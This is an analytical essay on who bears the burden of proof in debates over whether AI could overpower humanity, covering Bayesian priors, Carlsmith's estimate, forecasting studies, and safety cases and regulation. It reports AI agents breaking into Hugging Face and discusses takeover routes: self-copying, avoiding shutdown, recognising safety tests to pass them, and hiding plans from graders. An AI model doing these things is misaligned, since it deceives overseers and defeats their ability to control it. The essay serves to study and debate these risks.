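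The philosopher Nicholas Rescher separated two duties that people often confuse. Anyone who makes a claim has to support it, and this duty stays with them for the whole discussion. The duty to answer the latest evidence passes back and forth. Suppose Farah claims that AI systems would defeat people in a struggle for control, and cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face. George responds that OpenAI could still end their runs. Farah then has to show that later agents could prevent this. If the discussion ends before she does, she hasn't established her claim. George hasn't shown that people would win, but he doesn't have to, because he never claimed they would.

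Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, compare Whately's account with eight later ones. They conclude that a presumption is a status we give to a claim, which shifts the burden of proof at one point in a discussion. In this sense, Farah could fairly start by presuming that the smarter side wins. George would then have to give a specific reason to doubt it, such as that people own the power stations. If he did, Farah would need an argument about power stations and couldn't just repeat the presumption.

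Walton's *Burden of Proof* connects the subject to some traditional fallacies. An argument from ignorance treats the failure to prove one side as proof of the other. For example, it is a fallacy to conclude that people couldn't stop a superintelligence because nobody has shown how they would, or that a takeover is impossible because nobody can describe one convincingly. Another fallacy is begging the question, which means relying on a premise that an opponent has no reason to accept unless they already accept the conclusion.

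How much someone has to prove depends on what they claim. A civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, a person who says that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone needs much stronger arguments than one who says that it might.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, places the whole burden of proof on them. The reviewer says the claim that superintelligent machines will inevitably kill everyone is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, but finds only thought experiments, unexamined premises and a definition of intelligence that already contains the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. By that definition, any sufficiently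 intelligent system must be an agent that shapes the world. But a system can predict without steering, as Google Maps does when it predicts a traffic jam it can't clear.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have begged the question if they had argued from the definition alone. But we can accept their definition, as we can Legg and Hutter's, and then ask for evidence that AI systems will be intelligent in this sense. Later events count against some of the reviewer's evidence that they won't be. Agents running on language models broke into Hugging Face, though the review in Reason said that such models can't act in the world and that the parts that turn them into agents are conventional software that engineers can interpret.

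Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Kraus (2025), in his Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They expect people to lose to a superintelligence as surely as they would lose to the chess engine Stockfish, so in their view anyone who expects people to win has to explain why this contest would be an exception. Kraus notes that they also compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But a modern army already has modern weapons, and part of what Yudkowsky and Soares need to show is that a superintelligence could get the equivalent.

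The reviewer's demand for extraordinary evidence doesn't settle who has to provide it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that sceptical and worried forecasters both accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics find it extraordinary that AI would kill all humans, who have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried forecasters think the extraordinary claim is that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter.

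We could also give neither side the presumption. Kraus thinks the book's thesis is unproven but that it's far too early for sceptics to declare victory, because "uncertainty cuts both ways". In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a way to describe such uncertainty. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides don't, but you know nothing about the other three. You can be sure of only one star, but there could be as many as four. In the terms CSET recommends, your belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6 and the plausibility of this result is 4/6.

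A sceptic who asks what anyone has established will look at the 1/6, and a worried person who asks what could happen will look at the 4/6, even if they agree about the die. But to bet on the next roll, they would need a single number, which would depend on what they assumed about the three unknown sides.

### How much the starting point matters

Probability theory can show what an assumption of this kind does to the conclusion. Let $H$ be the claim in dispute and $E$ some new evidence. Bayes' theorem says that

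$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

To get the odds of a claim after seeing the evidence, we multiply the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is ten times more likely when the claim is true, prior odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. With the same evidence, prior odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

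| Prior probability | Evidence 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence, reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. The table also makes the demand for extraordinary evidence precise. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 0.1 percent needs evidence that is about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

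Evidence this strong needn't look impressive. The odds against any particular result in a lottery with six numbers out of 49 are about 14 million to one, but people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the result. The paper would hardly ever print exactly those six numbers if different numbers had been drawn, so a single printed line can outweigh the odds against them.

The strength of the evidence about AI is much harder to judge. If Farah thinks the attack on Hugging Face is ten times more likely in a world where AI systems will eventually overpower us than in one where they won't, it should change her view a lot. But George may think careless companies would have such incidents in either world, and then the attack should hardly change his.

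### Comparing AI with what?

People often get a prior from a reference class, a set of past cases that they consider similar to the new one. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such cases into a probability. If something happened in $s$ out of $n$ cases, the rule gives it a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ in the next one.

Suppose Hana treats AI as a new technology. She lists 98 major technologies, none of which destroyed humanity or took control of it, so the rule gives her a prior of 1 in 100. Ivan treats AI as a new kind of agent. He lists ten meetings between more and less intelligent agents and decides that the less intelligent side lost control in five of them, so his prior is 6 in 12. These are the two starting points in the calculation above. If both then see evidence that raises the odds tenfold, Hana ends up at 9 percent and Ivan at 91 percent.

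Both lists are less objective than they look. None of the technologies on Hana's list made plans of its own. Her record would also contain no extinctions even if some of these technologies had been very dangerous, because nobody would be around to record one, so near misses would be better evidence.

Ivan's result depends on which meetings he counts. The worried forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. But greater intelligence hasn't given elephants any power over moths. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers it more important that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that creates AI systems. He leaves open whether this control will be good enough.

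There are many other classes to choose from. An article in Reason suggests markets, which predict scarcity, steer resources without anyone fully understanding them, and have brought prosperity rather than catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare giving a superintelligence the right goals to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. Kraus notes that they also list ways AI could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, such as its ability to copy itself. He replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. One could also classify the argument rather than the technology. A participant worried about AI in Rosenberg and colleagues' study conceded that long arguments with vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong.

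Someone who can't decide between Hana's class and Ivan's could give each half the weight. The prior is then 25.5 percent, and tenfold evidence raises it to about 77 percent. This is much closer to Ivan's result than to Hana's, because nearly all of the average comes from his 50 percent. Giving an alarming comparison even half the weight can therefore lead to a high estimate, so it is worth checking whether the comparison deserves that much.

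### Multiplying six premises

Another approach is to divide the argument into premises and estimate each one. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful agentic AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
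| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This scales to the disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total estimate is about 5 percent, but he calls it highly unstable and says readers should rely very little on the numbers. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent.

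The presumption that the smarter side wins mainly affects the fifth premise, which Carlsmith gives a probability of only 40 percent, even assuming that AI systems have already sought power in harmful ways, perhaps causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. He expects people to respond to serious failures with recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly, if safer systems can't compete with riskier ones, or if misaligned systems behave well until it is too late to stop them.

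If Carlsmith had been certain that the AI systems would succeed, his total would have been about 13 percent. So the presumption could have multiplied his original estimate by two and a half at most. The rest of his doubt was about whether people would build such systems and what goals they would have.

### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called this number "much too low". He also thought it might be more natural to list the ways things could go wrong than to require a chain of premises.

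Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, which multiplied to about 2 percent, but Trump won. According to *The multiple stage fallacy*, Silver probably judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win all the earlier ones.

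A small example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and we don't know whether AI is easy or hard to control. If it is easy, each thing has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, and if it is hard, each has a 90 percent chance. We consider both equally likely, so the chance for each thing taken alone is 50 percent, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

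$$0.5 \times 0.1^3 + 0.5 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.365$$

or almost three times as much. Once one thing has gone wrong, we should strongly suspect that AI is hard to control and expect the others to go wrong too.

Carlsmith avoids the simplest form of this mistake because he conditions each probability on the earlier premises. But *The multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who know to do this still find it hard to change their beliefs enough for a situation they are only imagining. Many people also hesitate to give any premise more than 90 percent. If they never go above that for any of six premises, they can't give the conclusion more than about 53 percent, however good the evidence is.

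In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that this is a real concern, but replied that leaving a claim in one piece is also risky because it can hide how many separate things have to be true. This seems right, since "the superintelligence takes over" sounds like one event but may require the system to escape notice, get resources and defeat everyone who resists.

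### The same trick in reverse

A worried participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study noticed that each side multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for the outcome it finds unlikely. The participant called it "default-success" reasoning when sceptics list everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out, and "default-failure" reasoning when worried people list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires four things to go right and each has a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, humanity has only a 24 percent chance of surviving.

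Listing alternatives can exaggerate a risk as well. Suppose there are five independent ways for AI systems to take control, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

So people can get the number they want by thinking of more routes to raise it or more premises to lower it.

But the routes are not independent. Nearly all of them require AI systems with goals that conflict with ours, and good monitoring could block several at once. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that developers get the goals right, in which case every route fails. Otherwise, each route has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, independent of the others. Each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 46 percent. If all five routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 20 percent.

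Doing the calculation twice can catch both kinds of mistake. Someone who gets a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from a chain of things that must go wrong should also estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe from a chain of things that must go right. If the second estimate is 24 percent, the two add up to 29 percent instead of 100, so at least one chain leaves out something important.

### What eight weeks of discussion changed

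If people disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions, more discussion may not help much. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were much more worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The other 13 participants were experts in relevant fields.

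Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The table shows the median for each group.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
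| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly moved towards each other, although each could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried participants' estimates dropped a little, but not entirely because of the debate. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave the growing public and political attention to AI risk as a reason.

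Although their headline numbers differed, the two groups gave almost the same chance that powerful AI would be developed. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed more about how quickly such systems would become far superior to people, what goals the systems would have, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

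The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI systems ruled over a large human population didn't count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found the focus on extinction misleading, and guessed that extremely bad outcomes might be five times as likely as extinction.

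The question expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. That is a big update, equivalent to seeing evidence about ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, but it would leave the sceptic far below the worried group. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

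Some evidence might push people in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how the risk from AI would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Ten said this would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful systems, and others as a sign that dangerous ones were coming.

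The groups also trusted different people. The sceptics would learn more from superforecasters becoming worried than from any other event on the list. If leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median worried participant would lower their forecast from 25 percent to 6 percent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

This is some evidence that argument alone rarely changes people's priors about AI risk. But Rosenberg and colleagues studied only 22 people and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might be easier to persuade. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

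According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 checked predictions from a larger tournament that the institute had held in 2022. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to AI achievements that had since happened, and the AI experts had also badly underestimated progress. This gives reason to distrust sceptical forecasts that depend on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence about who would win a struggle for control, since forecasters who misjudge how fast AI improves may still be right about how hard it would be for AI to overpower us.

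### Three questions that remain open

Kraus thinks the case for certain doom depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled. He asks how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals, whether one with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system able to solve the problem of AI goals for us would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are clever enough to help and safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect methods that work on weak systems to fail on the first system strong enough to defeat us. Kraus thinks this requires a sharp break between weak and strong systems, which he considers far from certain.

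Kraus responds to the story of a successful takeover by looking at the obstacles the AI system overcomes. The system steals a copy of itself and gets into biology laboratories, so better security at AI companies and laboratories might stop it. The story shows how a takeover could happen, but the takeover could also fail at any of these obstacles.

He also finds it implausible that people would do so little before then. In the story, hundreds of companies use a system that can solve the most famous problem in mathematics, yet its developer does no serious safety testing and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides, since OpenAI failed to act in time on early signs but investigated the attack afterwards.

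The more confident a side wants to be, the more it has to show about these questions. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. To reach that figure by multiplying the probabilities of a bad answer to each of the three questions, Yudkowsky would need those probabilities to average about 99.8 percent. Someone who gives each bad answer a 50 percent chance still gets a total risk of 12.5 percent, which is enough to worry about.

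A sceptic can reach 0.12 percent by giving each bad answer a chance of about 11 percent, which sounds far less extreme than 99.8 percent. But these must be conditional probabilities. A sceptic who learned that a superintelligence with the wrong goals was coming, and still gave it only an 11 percent chance of defeating us, would need to explain what would stop it.

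## Who has to prove what before such a system is built?

Most people who insure their house against fire don't expect it to burn down. They buy insurance because a fire would cost them far more than the premium. Likewise, a government might think that people would probably defeat a hostile superintelligence and still have good reason to stop a company from building one. Whoever decides whether a company trains such a system can't wait for everyone to agree about who would win, since that could take decades. So the burden of proof may fall on a different side in that decision than in the debate over who would win.

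### How likely is too likely?

Suppose a system would bring a benefit $B$ if it went well and a loss $L$ if it led to catastrophe, which has probability $p$. On average, building it is worth $(1-p)B - pL$, while not building it is worth 0. Building is therefore the worse choice if

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, this threshold is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1 percent.

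| Size of the loss compared with the benefit | Refuse if the probability of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |

The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 ended with median estimates, for all AI until 2100, of 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold is about 0.1 percent, and both estimates exceed it. People who disagree this much about a probability can therefore still agree about what to do, although a single system would carry less risk than these estimates suggest.

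The threshold also affects how much the case against building a system depends on the presumption that the smarter side wins. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a system would try to take control. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, building it is too risky if such an attempt would succeed more than about one time in ten. Opponents of the project then don't have to show that the smarter side usually wins, and the developer has to show that this system would lose at least nine times in ten. But if the loss is only 100 times the benefit, the threshold rises to about 1 percent, and the attempt would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time to justify not building the system.

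### Trouble with the numbers

Nobody knows how large the loss would be compared with the benefit, and the answer depends partly on ethics. Suppose two officials, Jonas and Karin, agree on every question about AI, including that a certain system would save 80 million lives if it went well and kill all 8 billion people if it went badly. Jonas counts only these people, so for him the loss is 100 times the benefit, and he would refuse to allow the system if it had a 1 percent chance of going badly. Karin also counts 8 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, so for her the loss is about 100,000 times the benefit, and she would refuse at a 0.001 percent chance.

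Refusing is also rarely final, since a developer can usually build the system later. Suppose a year's delay costs 2 percent of the benefit and lowers the probability of catastrophe from $p$ to $q$. Waiting is better if

$$p - q > 0.02 \times \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, a year's delay is worth it even if it lowers the risk by only one in 50,000. If the loss is three times the benefit, the delay has to lower the risk by half a percentage point.

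Two percent of the benefit could still mean many lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. The point about authoritarian governments matters most for the calculation, because waiting could make $q$ larger than $p$ if a less careful developer used the year to get ahead. A larger possible loss would then be a stronger reason not to wait.

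Another problem is that $p$ isn't fixed. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Amodei said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". If that risk were fixed, building would be a bad bet whenever the loss was more than three times the benefit. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

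He is right that people can change $p$, but somebody still has to check whether they have changed it enough. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei says AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes it.

### When the loss is enormous and the probability tiny

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. Suppose somebody claims a new weather satellite has a one in a billion chance of causing the loss of $10^{15}$ future lives. Nobody could prove that the chance is smaller, and the expected loss is a million lives, so we would have to keep the satellite on the ground. But somebody else could claim that it has a one in a billion chance of saving just as many. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet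 by making an absurdly large threat or promise.

If we decided to ignore any probability below one in a million, that cut-off would have to apply to the whole project of building superintelligence. Otherwise, if each training run carried a tiny risk, a developer could dismiss every run separately while the total became serious. A risk of one in a million per day, for example, adds up to about 1 percent over 10,000 days.

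This objection is good against somebody who wants to ban AI because of a one in a billion risk, but much weaker against somebody who puts the risk at 20 percent, or even 0.1 percent. Engineers design large dams for floods that have less than a one in a thousand chance of happening in any given year, and people accept this as a reasonable precaution.

### Safety first

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000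 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

Scientists could reach a consensus by studying evidence, but public support is a matter of consent. People might accept that a superintelligence would be safe and still not want to share the world with one. A developer who met the scientific condition might therefore still not be allowed to build one.

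It isn't obvious how scientists would reach this consensus, because they can't test a system that nobody is allowed to build. They would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that safety methods won't carry over from weak systems to a superintelligence, those tests could never justify lifting the ban. A supporter of the ban can accept this. If the only way to find out whether a superintelligence is safe is to build one, that is a reason not to build one.

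Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Under a permanent ban, developers could not build such a system whatever evidence they offered.

Proposals for "affirmative safety" are closer to the way governments treat new medicines. A developer would have to give regulators positive evidence that its system keeps certain risks below agreed limits, not just report that nobody had found a problem.

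All these rules are versions of the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, because doing nothing has risks too. If a government blocks an AI system because it may cause a catastrophe, it may also block a cure for cancer. One reply is to apply the principle only to losses that humanity can't recover from. A late cure is terrible for those who die waiting for it, but humanity could still correct that mistake, which would be impossible after extinction.

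### Danger first

Others would place more of the burden on people who want restrictions. Thorstad writes that the level of international concern about existential risk from AI is unprecedented and needs a correspondingly strong argument. His examples include the British government's 2023 summit, a donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. He considers the argument from power-seeking one of the two main arguments for this concern, and he thinks its leading versions fail. The other, that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, has also met serious objections.

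Thorstad concludes that people who worry about the risk urgently need better arguments, though he doesn't conclude that governments should do nothing. He adds that doubts about the risk may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

This is a good point about charity, because a donor can't spend the same dollar on both AI safety and malaria nets. It is less convincing as an objection to a safety test that delays a new model by a few weeks. An argument too weak to justify a worldwide ban could easily justify such a test. By the calculation above, showing that the risk is more than a fraction of a percent may be enough, and that is much easier than showing that catastrophe is likely.

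Another drawback of waiting for proof of danger is that the most convincing proof, a superintelligence defeating humanity, would come too late to act on. Before that, people can learn only from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and these leave room for disagreement about what a much smarter system would do.

### Policy without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think the available estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, particularly policies that restrict what people may do. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI catastrophes.

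Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to cope with harm of any kind. Governments could protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and require companies to report accidents. These measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. The two also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so some policies meant to prevent a catastrophe could leave society less able to survive one.

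Resilience works best when people can recover from the first failure and learn from it, so it helps less against a permanent loss of control. Governments also still have to choose when nobody states a probability, and one that lets a company train a superintelligence acts as though the risk were below its threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the same is true of the weather satellite, and that governments shouldn't restrict people because of a risk that nobody can estimate.

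### What a safety case would have to say

If developers have to show that a system is safe, they need to know what would count as showing it. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe with administrator access to a data centre.

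*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems as well as deploying them. It argues that developers should be able to explain why a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and one way to do that is to set a threshold like the one above.

A safety case usually breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, a developer who claims that a training run won't lead to a loss of control could argue that the system is too weak to take control, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

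The developer of a superintelligence can hardly argue that the system is too weak to be dangerous. If the developer relies on safeguards, it has to show that people can contain an agent much smarter than they are. An assessor who presumes that the smarter side wins will reject that claim unless the developer gives specific reasons, such as that the system has no internet access and that several people can independently cut its power. An assessor who doesn't presume this should still ask for such reasons, because the developer is the one claiming that the safeguards will hold.

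To argue that the system wouldn't try, the developer needs evidence about its goals, and much of that comes from tests. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, since a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. But the system might behave differently outside the tests.

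Passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence of harmlessness as systems get smarter, because a smarter system can be better at recognising tests. Suppose assessors think there is a 10 percent chance that a system has dangerous goals, and a harmless system always passes their tests. If a dangerous system would fail 99 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of dangerous goals to about 0.1 percent. But if a dangerous system can usually recognise the tests and would fail only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9 percent, so the assessors have learned almost nothing. They would need other evidence, perhaps from examining the system's internal workings.

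### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

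Asking for a safety case before training is a significant change, because a system can do harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in internal tests. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

Some of the guidelines address systems that recognise tests. Developers should measure how often a model notices it is being tested, and set limits beyond which they won't proceed. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is planning. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

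In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed. But a company that judges its own safety cases has a reason to be lenient, especially if its competitors are catching up.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Altman and Brockman warn that even a system designed to do what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded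 human understanding. If so, developers can't show that a superintelligence is safe just by showing that it has good goals. OpenAI points out that pausing its own training in September hurt it competitively. On 30 November it asked for common standards, which it thinks would let companies be careful without falling behind.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports several problems with this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Perplexity also measures only prediction, so two models with the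 same score could differ greatly in how much power they could gain.

### Who can stop a developer now?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it, and it treats such models as a systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But it doesn't need official approval before it trains or releases the model, though regulators can restrict or withdraw it later. So the developer has to show that it is managing the risks, while the regulator has to find grounds for stopping the model.

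Illinois SB 315 relies on audits so that developers aren't the only ones checking their safety claims. But an audit doesn't show that a developer's safety plan is strong enough if the auditor may check only whether the developer followed it. Zvi similarly worries that a determined company could easily game mandatory risk reports. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses.

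In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP notes that the accord is voluntary, so a company that builds a system without proving anything breaks no law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company that goes back on such promises could put the public at risk.

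At the end of November, Amodei therefore proposed binding rules. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it, and the government could block either step if the model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't kept up. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

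Under this proposal, a developer has to justify each step beyond the limits. But Amodei puts the burden of proof on those who object to building such systems at all. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for developers to stop until scientists agree that such systems can be built safely.

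Congress may have to choose between these approaches. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest that the states may act faster than Congress. AP expects a bill to be hard to pass in Congress because legislation moves slowly and Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back.
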